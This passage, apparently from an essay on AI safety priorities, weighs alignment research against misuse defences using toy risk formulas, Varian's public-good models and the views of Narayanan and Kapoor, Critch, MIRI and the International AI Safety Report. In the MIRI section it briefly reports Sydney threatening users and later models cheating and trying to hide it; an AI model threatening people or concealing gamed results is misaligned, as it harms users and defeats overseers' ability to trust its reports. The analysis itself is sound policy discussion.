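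AI would be a best-shot problem only if one team found a reliable way to control it and everyone else were willing and able to copy that method. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives some reason to expect copying. One country's use of a safety finding doesn't prevent others from using it, and findings tend to spread in a field where researchers have usually published their work. But some safety techniques also make AI more capable, so governments may keep them secret for military reasons.

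The makers of unguarded models won't copy another developer's refusal training, so their models would remain a risk, but they might well copy a cheap and reliable method of intent alignment. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 40 per cent. If one developer eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to 37 per cent, but if all ten adopt a method that halves their risk, it falls to 22 per cent. Published research can therefore reduce the risk much more than one company's good practice can, although it also gives malicious owners more obedient models.

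The best-shot case also has a funding problem. In Varian's analysis, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. That party does too little because it ignores the benefit to the others. If ten countries benefit equally from safer AI, the one that pays for the research counts only a tenth of the benefit. Market demand will cover some of the gap, since customers pay for models that follow instructions, but they have less reason to pay for methods that matter only with more dangerous systems.

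### Moot or just less urgent?

Alignment research is moot if doing more of it would not reduce the total risk. It has lower priority if the same money or time would reduce the risk more elsewhere. Critics who show that misuse is the larger danger have argued for giving alignment research lower priority, but they haven't shown that it is moot.

The formula gives a rough way to compare priorities. Suppose *u* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.2. Cutting *m* by 0.1 lowers the total risk by 0.01, while cutting *u* by 0.1 lowers it by 0.08. If both cuts cost the same, money should go to preventing misuse first. If cutting *u* costs more than eight times as much as cutting *m*, alignment research is the better use of money, even in this pessimistic case.

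If no treaty, export control or defence can lower *u*, then moving money from alignment research to those measures would achieve nothing and would give up the small benefit that alignment research brings. The case for moving the money therefore depends on defences or restrictions working, at least to some extent.

Fox (2025) makes a similar argument about politics in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*. He recommends spending on alignment while policy is blocked, because politicians have little to gain from safety measures and much to lose when public attention is elsewhere. His case was stronger in March 2025 than it is now, because the incidents and political disputes of 2026 have drawn far more attention to AI safety.

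The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a reason to prioritize alignment research less, and it doesn't depend on malicious users. He thinks the largest share of the risk to humanity's survival comes from problems other than individual AI systems being misaligned with their users or creators. For example, many companies could each run an obedient AI and still push one another into dangerous competition. Alignment research would do little to prevent that, but it would still reduce the risk from misaligned systems.

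### How different groups would divide the effort

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most new effort into resilience, meaning defending attack surfaces, but would not abandon work on models. In their essay with Lazar, they call it "good news" that researchers are testing the limits of current alignment techniques, and say that existing models' grasp of moral situations might be a basis for sturdier methods. But they doubt that technical work alone can prevent even accidental harm from autonomous agents. Their approach is attractive if attackers will get unguarded models anyway and more money would quickly improve defences, but less so if a single successful attack would be irreversible.

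Varian's simple model of attack and defence gives some support to this approach. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If effort costs the attacker less, the defender must make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. Unguarded models help the attacker by making attacks cheaper. Spending on resilience is useful to the extent that it makes defence cheaper.

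MIRI's priority is the international halt its researchers have proposed. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page that accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the current way of building AI a dead end for alignment, because developers grow systems whose inner workings they barely understand. It also argues that developers who say they need stronger models to study alignment "can stop pushing", because existing models already provide enough material to occupy researchers for decades. For instance, nobody knows exactly why Sydney threatened its users, or why later models have cheated and tried to hide it.

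MIRI therefore thinks alignment research needs time more than it needs better models. On its view, *m* in the formula is very high if developers keep going, and research can't lower it before superintelligence arrives. A halt would postpone that danger and keep future unguarded models from becoming much stronger, though it would not remove existing ones. If governments can't agree on a halt or enforce it, then on MIRI's view there is little hope from rushed alignment research. People who expect today's methods to keep improving have more reason to continue that research without a halt.

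Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these approaches in the International AI Safety Report. They cover technical safeguards, open-weight models and societal resilience as parts of one subject, and make no specific policy recommendations. They also disagree less with the advocates of resilience than it may seem, since Kapoor was in the report's writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

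The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities for assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. Its 2026 edition made resilience a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use those methods.

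Several layers of defence stop more attacks than one, but an attacker with an unguarded model avoids some of them. Suppose that a harmful request to a commercial chatbot must get past the model's refusals, an outside filter and society's own defences, and that each independently misses a fifth of the attempts. Then 0.8 per cent of attempts succeed. An attacker with an unguarded model faces only society's defences, so 20 per cent succeed. That layer still stops most attempts, but the success rate is 25 times as high. Against this attacker, improving society's defences so that they miss only a tenth of attempts would halve the successes, while a better filter on the commercial chatbot would make no difference.
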